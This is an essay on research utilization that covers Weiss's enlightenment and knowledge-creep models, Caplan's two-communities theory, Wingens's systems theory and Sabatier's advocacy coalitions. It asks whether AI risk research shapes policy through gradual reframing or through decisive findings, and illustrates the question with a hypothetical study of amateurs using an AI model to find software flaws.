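# How Research Reaches Policy: The Enlightenment and Two-Communities Models, and What They Imply for AI Risk Research

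## What it means for officials to use research

Research utilization is the branch of social science that studies whether and how governments use research. It took shape in the United States in the 1970s, after a decade in which the federal government had funded far more social research than before. Two ideas from that period are still central to the field. According to the two-communities theory, research goes unused because researchers and officials belong to separate communities with different values, rewards and language. According to the enlightenment model of the American sociologist Carol Weiss, research does influence policy, but mainly by changing how officials understand a problem, over years and often without anyone noticing. Both ideas are relevant to AI because much of the research on its risks is intended partly for governments, and it is unclear what governments do with it.

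### The spending and the complaints

The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) dates the arrival of "big" social science from 1966, when the sociologist James Coleman and his colleagues reported on equality of opportunity in American schools. The study, which Congress had ordered two years earlier, covered 600,000 students and 60,000 teachers in 4,000 public schools. Its most disputed finding was that family background explained test results as much as the schools' characteristics did. The government then ran large randomised experiments to test a negative income tax (cash payments to people on low incomes), housing allowances, health insurance and electricity prices that varied with the time of day. Researchers also evaluated the programmes of the Great Society, President Johnson's campaign against poverty, and in the 1970s some reported costly failures.

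A survey in the National Academies' *The Framework of Social Knowledge Production and Application* put federal spending on social research and development at about $1 billion in fiscal 1977. Program evaluation, official statistics and related activities brought the total to $1.8 billion. An estimate for 1963 was a little over $210 million, which also included statistics but used a different definition of what to count.

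In November 1974, Senator Hubert Humphrey complained that Congress often lacked the information it needed when it took up major social questions, despite the money spent on social research. He asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, to find out why. Its head, the Comptroller General, reported in *Social Research and Development of Limited Use to National Policymakers* (Staats, 1977) that none of the agencies he reviewed had a system for identifying what national policymakers wanted to know, and that most demonstration projects were too narrow to tell them much. Senior officials in ten departments and agencies said they were dissatisfied with how the government planned social research and used the results.

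Staats noted that Congress had authorised most of this research to serve agencies and state and local governments, and he declined to judge whether it had served them well. A study that didn't help a senator might still have been very useful to a county welfare office.

Researchers, for their part, complained that officials ignored their findings or picked out the ones that suited them. A National Research Council committee reported in 1978 that it had no systematic evidence on whether efforts to connect research with policy were working. A centre to study research utilization opened at the University of Michigan in 1970 and closed in 1985. When the National Research Council returned to the question in 2012, it still found no satisfactory explanation of how governments use science.

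Whether officials ignored the research of the 1960s and 1970s depends a good deal on what counts as "using" it.

### One study, three kinds of use

To illustrate the differences, suppose a university team asks a hundred people with no training in computer security to find exploitable flaws in widely used software. Half have help from an AI model and half have only a search engine. The people with the model find dozens of flaws, and the others find almost none.

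Instrumental use means applying a specific finding to a specific decision. Suppose an official at a cybersecurity agency has to decide whether AI developers must warn software makers before they release a new model. She plans to leave the matter to the companies, but after reading a study she requires thirty days' notice instead. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) defines instrumental use strictly, as a single study leading someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Under this definition, even a careful reading of the study would not count if the official would have required the notice anyway.

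Conceptual use means that research changes how an official understands a problem, without settling any one decision. Officials at a health ministry have always assumed that serious hacking takes rare skill, so few people could attack their hospitals. The study weakens that assumption, either directly or through a newspaper story or a colleague's remark about the story. Three years later the ministry asks for money to replace old hospital software, on the premise that almost anyone might attack it, but no memo mentions the study. Carrie Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, thinks this kind of use is probably far more common than instrumental use and much harder to observe. Landry and colleagues define conceptual use more narrowly, as research changing how people interpret a problem but not what they decide. That definition seems too narrow, because the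 hospital budget did change, and few people would care about conceptual use if it could never affect what governments do.

In symbolic use, people cite research to support a position they have already taken. A legislator who has long wanted to license AI developers cites the study at a hearing. Her opponent, who hasn't changed position either, cites the same study to argue that amateurs with the model can find flaws in order to fix them, so access should be wide. Symbolic use has a poor reputation among researchers, but the National Research Council defends it up to a point, because opponents find an argument from evidence harder to ignore and tend to reply with evidence of their own.

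Some authors divide the categories further, separating tactical from symbolic use or adding imposed use, in which a higher authority requires officials to apply research, for instance as a condition of funding. None of these schemes is easy to apply to real cases. The same study can serve the cybersecurity official, the health ministry and the legislator in the same year, and the National Research Council doubts that officials themselves can say precisely which kind of use they are making of what they know. People may also use research without knowing it. *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (William T. Grant Foundation, 2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing there is research behind it. A city might likewise use the invented study unknowingly when it buys software built to a security standard.

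### Weiss's seven meanings

Weiss had worked with the US government for years when she published "The Many Meanings of Research Utilization" in 1979. The article, summarised on AcaWiki, distinguishes seven meanings of "using research". They differ in how research is supposed to reach policy, and so in what evidence of its use an investigator could expect to find.

In the knowledge-driven model, basic research leads to applied research, then development, then application, and knowledge gets used simply because it exists. This kind of use would be easy to trace, but Weiss thought it was rare in social science, whose findings are seldom compelling enough to force action and do not readily turn into technologies that others can copy. She added that policymakers are unlikely to listen until a condition has become a recognised political problem and they have agreed on the range of possible responses.

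The problem-solving model starts with a decision that someone has to make and a gap in what they know. Existing research fills the gap, or officials commission new research to fill it. This is the purest form of instrumental use and the easiest to trace, because the decision has a date and the finding came before it. Weiss listed the conditions it requires. Somebody must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The decision must depend at least partly on information, and someone must have identified which information. The research must supply that information in terms that fit the choice. Its results must be clear and strong, arrive while officials are still deciding, and not conflict with powerful political interests. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect this to happen regularly. She granted that some studies did affect decisions directly, but said these were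 usually low-level, narrow decisions.

Later evidence supports her claim that direct use is rare. The clearest modern cases are nearly automatic, such as the formula that turns census counts into seats in Congress. The National Research Council reports an estimate that programmes chosen for evidence of their effectiveness made up less than 0.2 percent of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in fiscal 2011.

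In Weiss's interactive model, researchers are one group among many, along with journalists, planners, interest groups and political aides, who pool what they know to make sense of a problem. The process is not linear. In some of the British cases that Weiss took from David Donnison, politicians had to decide before the researchers had finished. An investigator might be able to trace who met whom, but would struggle to separate the influence of the research from that of everything else they discussed.

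Under the political and tactical models, research leaves many citations and other records, but these are poor evidence that it influenced policy. In the political model, people have already taken sides and use research to support their positions. Citations accumulate whether or not anyone has changed their mind, although Weiss thought a finding with committed partisans had a better chance of affecting the outcome than one without them. In the tactical model, the content of the research hardly matters. An agency announces a study to deflect criticism, hires well-known researchers for their prestige, or funds enough academics to have defenders when Congress reviews its budget. Both models fall under symbolic use.

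Weiss believed that most social research reaches policy through what she called enlightenment, in which concepts and general ideas spread among the informed public and shape how officials think about social issues. This influence may be large but leave almost no evidence. She did not consider it reliably good, and remarked that it could result in "endarkenment", because sensational or mistaken ideas spread the same way as sound ones.

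Her last meaning treats research as part of a society's intellectual enterprise. Social science and policy influence each other, and both respond to the fashions of their time, which also influence what funders will pay for. This meaning is the hardest of the seven to trace, and it complicates the study of the others. If a wave of research on some subject comes just before a wave of laws on it, the research may have produced the laws, or the same public mood may have produced both. Later lists, such as the one in *The utilisation of health research in policy-making* (Hanney, Gonzalez-Block and colleagues), often include only the other six.

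### The question for AI risk research

The question for AI is whether risk research shapes policy more by gradually reframing problems or through single decisive findings. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A decisive finding would most likely be a capability demonstration like the invented study, meaning a test or event that shows what an AI system can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

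"Demonstration" had a different meaning in the 1970s. In the National Academies survey, it meant a small programme, run for a limited time in a real setting, to test whether a proposed policy was desirable. The housing-allowance experiments tested a remedy, whereas a capability demonstration tests what a machine can do. Showing that amateurs with an AI model can find software flaws does not establish whether a government should restrict the model, warn software makers or pay for repairs. This is some reason to expect that even a dramatic demonstration will do more to define a problem than to help officials choose a policy.

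There is also reason to expect the opposite. Weiss based her account on social science, whereas a test of a computer system is narrow, technical and often repeatable. Hanney and colleagues suggest that the more technical and specific research is, the more likely it is to be used directly, without political interference. Their own field offers only modest support for this. Health technology assessments measure whether particular treatments work and are worth the cost, and health systems often commission them to answer questions they have chosen themselves. It is hard to think of better conditions for instrumental use. Yet the evidence of direct effect on policy was "at best patchy", and a Dutch study in their review concluded that political arguments and interest groups determined the outcome.

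The two answers can also overlap. A startling demonstration might, within a week, change how officials see a problem, which would be conceptual use at a speed more often associated with instrumental use. Telling the possibilities apart requires evidence of when the change happened, whether it can be traced to the finding, and what would have happened without the finding.

If a finding is decisive, officials should change their position soon after it appears, and the new position should fit what the finding showed. Gradual reframing should instead bring new assumptions into one document after another, with no obvious turning point. Timing can mislead, though, because a government that acts the week after a demonstration may have spent three years coming to take the problem seriously and have been waiting for an occasion to act.

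Tracing the use of research depends on written records. Landry and his co-authors use a ladder of six stages: researchers transmit their results, and practitioners read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a decision, and finally apply them. A citation in a government report reaches only the third stage. Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, object that such ladders favour instrumental use. Knowledge that officials absorb conceptually mixes with experience, anecdote and received wisdom, and may leave few traces. Citations are therefore weak evidence of how research was used. Research may have reframed an issue without being cited, and a prominent citation may be symbolic rather than a sign that a finding decided the matter.

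This asymmetry is perhaps too convenient for the enlightenment model. If every gap in the record is consistent with silent influence, nothing could count against the model. A fair test requires positive evidence, such as officials who recall where an idea came from, or new vocabulary that appears in official documents only after the research. Investigators also face different problems depending on where they start. Tracing a study forward requires guessing where to look and for how many years, while tracing a law backward requires separating the research from every other influence on the law.

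The hardest thing to establish is whether the policy would have changed anyway, a question Hanney and colleagues raise. For a single finding, researchers can approach an answer by checking whether a draft of the rule predates it, whether another government saw the same result and did nothing, and whether an election, a lobbying campaign or a real attack came in the same month. These checks don't work when research gradually changes how officials see a problem, because there is no single event to remove. Researchers would need to compare the ministry with one whose staff had spent ten years reading something else.

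## The theory that researchers and officials live in separate worlds

According to the two-communities theory, Senator Humphrey's complaint and the researchers' complaints have the same cause. Researchers and officials live in such separate worlds that much research never becomes something an official can use.

Nathan Caplan, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, summarised the theory in a 1979 article, "The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization". He had himself studied a subject on which politicians had strong views. McKee (2019), in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Policy and Practice*, recounts that Caplan went into Detroit's worst-hit neighbourhoods with the journalist Philip Meyer during the 1967 riots because he doubted the usual explanation that the rioters were immature and deviant.

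The differences Caplan described, in values, rewards and language, can all appear in a single exchange. Suppose an economist spends four years on a paper about wage subsidies, because her university promotes people whose papers impress other economists. She concludes that a subsidy probably raises employment by between one and six percent, under certain assumptions. A deputy minister has to finish a bill before the summer, and he wants to know whether subsidies work.

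The idea resembles the "two cultures" of C. P. Snow, the British novelist and scientist who argued in 1959 that literary intellectuals and natural scientists had almost stopped understanding each other. According to Herring's *How the 1990 National Jewish Population Survey Was Used by Federation Professionals*, the German sociologist Matthias Wingens suggests that social researchers borrowed Snow's idea to explain why policymakers and practitioners did not use their work. The explanation is rather comfortable for researchers because it doesn't imply that their research was poor.

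The National Research Council calls the distinction between researchers and policymakers oversimplified but sees a "crude truth" in it, because the two groups have different jobs. Researchers try to understand the world in its complexity and state their conclusions as probabilities, while policymakers need a feasible response to a pressing problem, usually one they can explain in public.

### Four explanations and their remedies

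Caplan listed several versions of the theory. They all describe a gap between researchers and officials, but they attribute it to different causes and so lead to different remedies. The hypothetical study of amateurs who use an AI model to find software flaws can illustrate these versions.

One version of the theory blames a lack of personal trust. The official at the cybersecurity agency has never met the university team and can't tell whether they are careful people or publicity seekers. The remedy is for the two sides to get to know each other through regular meetings, staff exchanges, and perhaps a former student of the team working at the agency. A better-written report would help little, because her doubts are about the team.

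Another version of the theory holds that researchers and officials are in conflict over who sets the goals of policy. For example, researchers might recommend that AI developers give software makers thirty days' warning before each release. An official may understand their study perfectly and still think that elected politicians should decide how to weigh security against speed. Getting to know each other would not settle this conflict, so the two sides would have to agree on who decides what. The researchers might, for instance, estimate the effects of several notice periods and leave the choice to the minister.

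Some writers trace the trouble to researchers' fear that those in power will misuse knowledge. The researchers might publish less than they know because they worry that a security service will use their list of flaws to break into other countries' computers. The remedy is to protect researchers, for example with a right to publish, a say over who receives the data, and funding that doesn't depend on the agency. This conflicts with the remedy for missing trust, because a researcher who works closely with an agency finds it harder to refuse its requests. The National Research Council mentions a related tension, in that science draws part of its authority from its independence from politics.

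In the most hopeful version of the theory, the gap is a failure of communication. For example, a study might come out a year after the agency drafted its rule, in a journal the official doesn't read, with the main result on page nineteen. "Linking" arrangements could fix this by having someone find out what the agency needs to know, look for the relevant research and deliver it in time and in plain language.

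Herring's survey gives this version some support. In 1990 the Council of Jewish Federations, an umbrella body for American Jewish community organisations, carried out a large population survey, and Herring later asked senior federation staff how they had used it. He sent out 561 questionnaires and 65 percent came back. Most respondents said that they valued research, had time for it and trusted those who usually produced it for them. Seventy percent found the population survey relevant to their work, but 42 percent said it gave them little practical direction, and about 70 percent would have liked a version written for their own area. They had learned about it mainly from colleagues, meetings and a summary of highlights, rather than from the scholarly books based on it. Slightly more than a third were unsure whether they could rely on the findings. The staff were describing themselves, and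 they were not government officials, but their answers do show willing readers who lacked something that a better link could have supplied.

Most later efforts to close the gap have followed the communication version. The National Research Council describes "translation", in which specialists turn technical findings into summaries or lists of programmes that work. The US Department of Education, for example, supports ten regional laboratories that take results to schools much as agricultural extension agents take them to farmers. In "brokering", a third party such as a think tank passes questions and answers between researchers and officials. More ambitious schemes have the two groups work together from the choice of question onwards. The Council found that the record on translation was far from clear and that there had been little assessment of whether any of these innovations had the desired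 effect. That isn't evidence that they fail, but after more than thirty years of building links, there is little evidence that the most practical version of the theory works.

### Caplan's doubts about building more links

Caplan himself did not expect much from the theory's usual remedy, more links between researchers and officials. He thought it suited the kind of government decision that needed it least.

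Caplan concluded, partly from interviews with federal officials, that routine decisions about how to run a programme or manage an office already have working links to research. For example, the manager of a job-training scheme can commission an evaluation from the agency's own research staff, who know the scheme and work in the same building, and use the results to change the length of the course. If he is right, new arrangements for linking research to such decisions would mostly duplicate existing ones.

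Large national decisions are harder because officials first have to work out what the problem is. A government facing high unemployment can treat it as a shortage of skills or a shortage of jobs. Evaluations of training courses will help it run better courses, but they won't show whether the unemployed lack training or jobs, even if there are many of them and they are prompt and clearly written. Caplan concluded that officials need help formulating the problem at this level, and delivering more findings does not provide that help.

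He added that contact can make researchers and officials think less of each other. Linking is meant to help them understand each other by having them meet more often, but they may also find that they disagree about more than they had supposed. An official who has only read a team's careful prose might think less of its members after hearing them talk about politics for two hours. This is a serious problem for anyone who blames the gap on conflicting goals, because then the two sides may already understand each other well enough.

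German evidence from the 1980s fits Caplan's distinction. *Soziologie und Praxis* (Wingens 1987) reports interviews with leading people in education and labour-market policy. They agreed that the government's use of sociology had become professional, routine and pragmatic, but disagreed about whether this was good. Senior civil servants and the heads of the federal employment office thought it appropriate. Federal ministers and members of the parliamentary labour committee criticised it sharply, and some said that it only preserved the status quo when research ought to open a debate between rival interpretations of the problem. The people who ran programmes were therefore content, while those responsible for the large decisions felt they lacked what Caplan said links would not supply.

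The interviewees also said the most important condition for useful research was intensive interaction between researchers and the institution while a project was still taking shape. This gives some support to linking, but the interaction they described was about what to ask, and most translation starts after the researchers have their answer.

### A metaphor among other models

Dunn (1980), in *The Two Communities Metaphor and Models of Knowledge Use*, treated the two communities as a metaphor and compared it with other models of how people use knowledge. The label matters because a metaphor can aptly describe a familiar frustration, such as officials and professors living in different worlds, without predicting which studies will go unused. The National Research Council makes a similar criticism. It says the framework yields a long list of faults, from researchers who neglect policy questions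 to officials who have few incentives to read the research, but offers little guidance on which faults matter most or whether they operate everywhere.

The theory is easier to test when it is compared with other models. Its main rival in health research is the organisational-interest explanation. *Contribution mapping* (2012) describes this explanation as predicting that an organisation's needs, structure and role shape how its staff use research. For example, two officials might have taken the same degree at the same university, but one now works for a cybersecurity agency and the other for an industry ministry that wants AI companies to invest. If culture matters more, they should respond to the study of amateur hackers in much the same way. If organisational interest matters more, the cybersecurity official should circulate the study and the ministry official should look for its weaknesses.

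The National Research Council describes a comparison of government agencies in Scotland and England that dealt with drug misuse. The agencies' use of research depended a good deal on how they combined it with other evidence, how they coped with research scattered among them, and whether research and policy staff worked in the same place. This favours the organisational explanation, but not decisively, because someone who accepts the two-communities theory would also recommend putting the staff in one building.

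Other critics think the theory divides people into the wrong groups. Vivian Lin and Brendan Gibson, whose objections appear in *Knowledge in process?* (2010), ask whether it misses advocacy coalitions, which are alliances formed around shared beliefs about a policy that accept or reject research according to those beliefs. They also point out that some researchers already work inside the policymakers' domain. If they are right, researchers and officials should appear on both sides of a dispute. For example, a professor and a legislator who favour licensing AI developers would readily share studies with each other, and both would distrust studies by another professor who advises the opposition.

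The choice of model affects what investigators measure. An Australian team used a questionnaire that assesses how well a health organisation can use evidence. One part asked about relationships with researchers, a narrow focus that *Assessing organisational capacity for evidence-informed health policy and planning* (2021) traces to the two-communities theory. When the team examined the organisations more broadly, it found a range of important relationships with other people, which the questionnaire would have missed.

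Defenders of the two-communities theory can concede much of this criticism and keep their main claim. Newman, Cherney and Head found in *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* that Australian officials vary widely in their contact with universities, but officials and professors could differ greatly on average even so. Coalitions that include both groups still have to get answers from professors in time for policy deadlines. However, if the cultural gap is only one cause among several, defenders have to show how large a part it plays, which the metaphor alone can't do. They would need to measure the differences between the two groups and check whether the officials who most resemble researchers use more research, with organisation and political allegiance held constant.

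*New directions in evidence-based policy research* (2014) suggests that insisting on a gap may help to create one, by polarising people who were previously neutral. It also suggests that the problem may be specific to the United Kingdom, since Dutch studies give a different picture. The polarising effect is plausible, though hard to test. The claim about the United Kingdom is hard to reconcile with the theory's history, because Caplan was writing about Washington.

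### Wingens's systems theory

Wingens made a more radical objection in a 1990 article, "Toward a General Utilization Theory". He argued that a theory built on cultural difference must fail, and proposed one based on systems theory instead. Systems theory is a branch of sociology that treats science, politics, law and so on as separate systems, each with its own rules for handling information.

His argument belongs to a wider change in German research, which Lüders reviews in *Spurensuche. Ein Literaturbericht zur Verwendungsforschung* (1991). Older studies had pictured the use of research as a funnel into which science poured superior knowledge, and investigators looked for whatever was blocking the flow. From 1982 the German Research Foundation funded a programme of case studies, and the programme's leading theorists, the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Wolfgang Bonß, came to reject the funnel.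 They held that practice has its own rationality, different from that of science but not inferior to it. People in a ministry or a youth welfare office take research apart, keep what bears on their own problems and rebuild it in their own terms. Wingens and Stephan Fuchs thought that Beck and Bonß had inconsistently reintroduced the idea that science is superior. They wrote in 1989 that the proper question was how one institution reconstructs and uses knowledge that another has produced and labelled as scientific.

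If this is right, better relations between researchers and officials will not get a finding into policy unchanged. Suppose the economist with the paper on wage subsidies takes a job in the finance ministry. She keeps her training, her vocabulary and probably most of her values. Within months she is asking what a subsidy would cost this year, which department would pay for it and whether the coalition partner would vote for it. She understands the research as well as she did before, but she now uses it as the ministry needs it.

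If systems theory is right, policy documents should contain plenty of research, without its sources and caveats and adapted to each institution's work. Wingens found much the same in a study he reported in 1987 on vocational retraining under West Germany's employment law. He examined parliamentary debates, committee minutes and the monthly journals of two ministries, the trade union federation and the employers' association since the mid-1960s, and identified 2,333 passages that argued from sociological knowledge. The writers hardly ever named a source and mostly paraphrased vaguely. They used no academic theory, and each political actor had its own preferred selection of sociological knowledge.

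The documents also conflict with the idea of a cultural gap, because Wingens found no sign in them that sociology and politics saw the issues differently. Since the 1960s, all the political actors had treated the job problems of women, the old, the young and the unskilled as essentially a matter of education. The sociology they used supplied about a thousand statements on such groups, many of them about what their members lacked. Nobody used it to question whether education was the right way to see unemployment. The two-communities theory implies that such agreement should be helpful, but Wingens thought it had made sociology nearly useless as a source of new ideas, and he borrowed Weiss's word "endarkenment" for the result. Perhaps researchers need some distance from officials to have anything new to tell them.

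Defenders of the two-communities theory can draw a good reply from the same study. University sociology played no role in these documents. The knowledge came from research institutes outside the universities, and the officials Wingens interviewed complained that academic sociologists were remote from practice and wrote for one another. This closely matches Caplan's description. The institutes may have joined the officials' community while the professors stayed in their own. Published documents are also more likely to include research that suits the people who publish them, as Wingens partly conceded, so selection may explain the harmony between sociology and politics.

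Systems theory is also harder to refute. Lüders points out that if practitioners absorb research by dissolving it into their own knowledge, as Beck and Bonß hold, then research that nobody can identify any longer has succeeded, and complaints that social science is irrelevant may even be a sign of how widely it has spread. The enlightenment model has the same weakness. The two-communities theory can at least be tested, since it implies that officials who share researchers' training and habits will use more of their work.

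Tracking people who change jobs would help to decide between the two explanations. If culture is the obstacle, researchers who move into a ministry should continue for years to use research more than their colleagues do. If Wingens is right, they should soon use it in much the same way as everyone else there.

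## Theories of how ideas from research change policy, slowly or suddenly

The two-communities theory and Wingens's systems theory mostly explain why research reaches officials late, in altered form or not at all. Yet governments do change how they see large problems, and research sometimes contributes. According to the enlightenment model, this happens slowly, as ideas build up in officials' minds. Falk Daviter, a political scientist at the University of Potsdam, thinks the larger changes come suddenly, when one organisation takes over an issue from another and brings a different body of research with it.

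### How ideas creep into policy

Weiss set out the model mainly in two papers. In "Research for Policy's Sake" (1977), she wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted in Conaway). "Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion" (1980) describes how this happens. Weiss explained that the conventional title would have been "Knowledge Utilization in Decision-Making", but she thought both halves of it were misleading, because officials seldom use a piece of research like a tool and many policies take shape without anybody deciding on them.

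Weiss based this account on interviews with officials in American mental health agencies, but it applies just as well to the hypothetical health ministry whose staff had always assumed that serious hacking takes rare skill.

The research first has to reach the ministry, and it seldom arrives as a research report. Weiss, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, described five channels. Officials have staff who brief them, because nobody wants to look ignorant of evidence that opponents will use. Governments appoint commissions with members from industry, labour and the universities, and the commissions' reports publicise research along with a compromise the members have already negotiated. Newspapers and television matter partly because officials know that everyone else has seen the same story and will ask about it. Interest groups pass on findings that help their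 case. The fifth channel is "issue networks" of civil servants, academics, consultants and others who follow one subject for years, sit on committees together and exchange papers.

Legislators are surprisingly comfortable with research from interest groups. Weiss said they expect each side to exaggerate and assume the facts lie somewhere in between. When an academic presents data and claims to have no agenda, they wonder what his agenda really is.

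An official at the health ministry might therefore hear about amateur hackers from an aide, a newspaper and the hospital association in the same month, without reading the study. This is also a partial answer to the two-communities theory, because even if researchers and officials live in separate worlds, ideas can pass between them through people who belong to neither.

Next, the official combines what she has heard with everything else she knows. Weiss found that officials interpret research in the light of their own experience, their agency's records and conversations with colleagues and friends. The health official connects the finding with an attack on a hospital in the next region and with a friend's story about a teenager who got into his school's computers.

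Before long, an official can't say which part of her view came from research. This did not surprise Weiss, since even scientists, who have to cite their sources, struggle to trace where their ideas came from. She quoted a similar point that Caplan and his colleagues made in 1975, that an official who gives an example of using research has to separate the knowledge from the context she needed in order to remember it.

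The official is left with a different sense of what the problem is and what she can do about it. In Weiss's account, ideas from research influence which features of a situation officials accept as unchangeable and which they think they can change. The health official used to put up with old hospital software, much as she put up with old hospital buildings, and she worried about a few skilled gangs. Now she thinks almost anyone could attack the hospitals, so she sees the software itself as the problem.

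She and her colleagues then act on this view in small ways, without looking up the research. One rewrites the standard purchasing contract, another refuses a hospital's request to keep an outdated system for two more years, and a third adds a line to the budget request.

### Policies that nobody decides

Weiss called these small actions decision accretion. Somebody in a bureaucracy writes a memo, somebody else answers an inquiry or edits a draft regulation, and each step seems minor. Over time, though, the steps rule out one alternative after another, until the organisation has a policy that nobody remembers choosing. She thought most of daily life in a bureaucracy was nothing like the usual picture of a decision, in which the people with authority over a problem meet, compare the options and choose one. Her example of that picture was President Kennedy and his advisers working out how to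 respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

In one of her examples, a local programme calls a federal agency to ask what to do when more people want to enrol than it has places for. A staff member gives some off-the-cuff advice. Over the next few weeks, programmes in three more cities call with similar questions, and the staff repeat the advice. The agency now has a policy on enrolment, although nobody deliberately considered one.

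Repetition can also extend a policy well beyond the situation it was meant for. Weiss quoted Henry Kissinger on the double bookkeeping that kept the American bombing of Cambodia secret. According to Kissinger, officials set up the system in March 1969 for what they thought would be a single strike. When the bombing became a continuing practice about two and a half months later, they kept using the system without making a new decision about it. This is a weaker example than the telephone calls, because Kissinger had helped run the policy and had reasons to describe the secrecy as thoughtless rather than deliberate.

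Other policies are side effects. A town adopts strict environmental rules to protect its coastline and open spaces. The rules limit how many people can move there and in practice keep out poorer and minority families, even if nobody on the council considered this. A state agency that has run out of office space moves to a suburb with poor public transport. It then has fewer employees from the inner city, even though its equal opportunity office is trying to recruit more minority staff.

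Nobody in these cases would have looked for research, because nobody thought there was a decision to make. Even an excellent study of how transport affects who applies for a job would not have stopped the move to the suburb unless the person choosing the offices already assumed that bus routes matter. Weiss concluded in 1987 that research can influence policies of this kind only if its findings have spread so widely that staff take them for granted.

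Accretion is therefore a good explanation of why instrumental use is rare, but it doesn't show that conceptual use is common. The staff member who gave the advice about enrolment must have relied on some idea of what was fair or practical, and that idea could have come from research, habit or a previous boss. Weiss claimed only that staff draw on research to the extent that it has entered their understanding.

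Accretion also explains less about decisions that do resemble the Cuban one. If an agency has to approve or block a particular product by Friday, a known group of people will meet, and they will probably want evidence.

### Five or ten years, or more

Weiss thought it might take "5 or 10 years or more" for decision makers to respond to an accumulation of consistent evidence. *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) quotes this estimate from an article dated 1993, but the article seems to be a reprint, since AcaWiki dates what appears to be the same piece to 1973. If so, the estimate predates both of her main papers on enlightenment and can't be based on them. She also began the sentence with "perhaps", so the estimate is best treated as an informed guess.

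The estimate also covers only the time after the evidence has become consistent, so it leaves out any earlier years of disagreement. If researchers argue about a question for fifteen years and officials respond ten years after the researchers agree, the policy changes twenty-five years after the first study.

The political scientist Paul Sabatier arrived at a similar period by reviewing studies of many policy areas in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process* (1991). He concluded that research normally affects policy by enlightenment, as accumulated findings gradually change officials' beliefs about a problem's seriousness, its causes and the effects of existing programmes. He recommended that investigators follow a policy for at least a decade. One of his best examples was US airline regulation, where economists' criticisms of the inefficiencies caused by the federal regulator, the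 Civil Aeronautics Board, built up over years.

Enlightenment sometimes leads to no new policy. In 2007, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked Weiss, a guest in the class, how enlightenment differed from a paradigm shift, in which people replace their whole way of thinking about a subject. According to the class notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, she answered that a paradigm shift might be the end result of a long period of enlightenment. Usually, though, the result was a new way of thinking or talking about a situation, and sometimes it was mainly new vocabulary. This makes it hard to detect enlightenment by looking for new words in official documents, because officials may have adopted the words without changing how they think.

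### Three problems with the enlightenment model

Weiss herself pointed out the model's most basic weakness. In a 1986 article cited by Daviter, she described knowledge creep as largely a descriptive metaphor and said that little was known about its mechanisms or the conditions it needs. The metaphor describes a slow change that is hard to see, but doesn't explain why economists' views on airlines became accepted while their views on other subjects, such as rent control, often did not. Daviter found few successful attempts to fill this gap in the decades that followed.

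Defenders can reply that several steps in the process are specific enough to study. An investigator can count newspaper stories about a finding, or ask officials' staff what they put in their briefings. Weiss later added, in *The Interface between Evaluation and Public Policy* (1999), that enlightenment works best when "policy champions" support it, and she thought that open political systems make some countries more receptive to evaluation than others. These conditions make the theory more useful, but they also make "creep" a less accurate name, because an idea that needs a champion isn't spreading entirely by itself.

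The second problem is endarkenment, in which bad ideas can creep into policy as easily as good ones. Nothing in the process checks whether an idea is true, although the enlightenment model seems to imply that the truth will win without special effort. Newspapers pick striking results, interest groups pick results that help their case, and officials remember whatever fits their experience. As AcaWiki summarises her argument, newsworthy findings can crowd out important ones, and some research never gets noticed at all.

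Forgetting the source makes this worse. Suppose the university team discovers that it gave its amateurs unusually easy software to attack, and publishes a correction. The health official might read the correction and still think that anyone can hack a hospital, because she no longer connects her opinion with that study.

Open argument provides some protection against flawed research. Weiss noted that competing interest groups criticise each other's data, and that a group can lose the argument because its analysis is flawed. But this only works when somebody has a reason to object, so the ideas that everybody shares may be the ones most in need of checking. The political actors in Wingens's study, for example, all saw unemployment in the same way and had little reason to attack the research behind that view.

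The third problem is that an influence nobody can trace is hard to refute. Weiss wrote at the end of her 1980 paper that research can have "pervasive-if ultimately unmeasurable-effects", but a sceptic could say the same about almost anything officials read. Landry and colleagues mention a related complaint, that conceptual and symbolic use have become catchall categories into which investigators can put nearly any contact between an official and a piece of research.

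Weiss considered whether officials who said research had influenced them were only being polite. She decided they were not, because the rest of their interviews persuaded her that they were honest. That is a fair reason to think they were sincere, but sincere officials can still be wrong about where their ideas came from.

A better reply is that the model makes some predictions that could fail. Weiss told the MIT class that enlightenment was much less common in legislatures than in bureaucracies. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, members of Congress read for about ten minutes a day, mostly things their staff have chosen, and learn the rest by talking to people. If research changes policy by gradually influencing the people who read it, new assumptions should usually appear in agencies' documents before they appear in legislators' speeches. If they regularly appeared in the speeches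 first, gradual influence would be a poor explanation.

### Why evidence changes means more easily than aims

Sabatier tried to develop the enlightenment model into a theory of policy change. He thought the theory should focus on advocacy coalitions, which can include officials, legislators, lobbyists, researchers and journalists, and can last for a decade or more. In air pollution policy, for example, one coalition might want strict federal rules while another prefers to rely on markets and the states.

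Sabatier divided a coalition's beliefs into core and secondary ones. Core beliefs include how much the government should intervene in markets and how much authority Washington should have relative to the states. Secondary beliefs are about how to put the core beliefs into practice. In the 1980s, for example, American specialists argued about whether the limit for ozone should be 0.10 or 0.08 parts per million, and about the effects of using tall chimneys or scrubbers, which clean the smoke, at power stations. Someone who favours strict federal rules can learn that scrubbers work better or worse than she thought without giving up her core beliefs.

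Sabatier therefore expected evidence to change mostly secondary beliefs. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), who describe a later version of the theory, divide the core into "deep core" beliefs about values in general and "policy core" beliefs about the subject at hand. People filter what they hear through all these beliefs, so they judge evidence against a core belief partly by that same belief.

Sabatier thought that opposing coalitions were most likely to learn from each other when a question was technically tractable and concerned important secondary beliefs, and when the two sides had to face each other in a professional forum. A scientific panel on ozone limits would meet these conditions, unlike a televised debate about whether the federal government is too powerful. The core of a policy usually changes only when another coalition replaces the dominant one, which he expected to result mainly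 from outside events, such as a change in the price of oil or the Republican victories of 1980.

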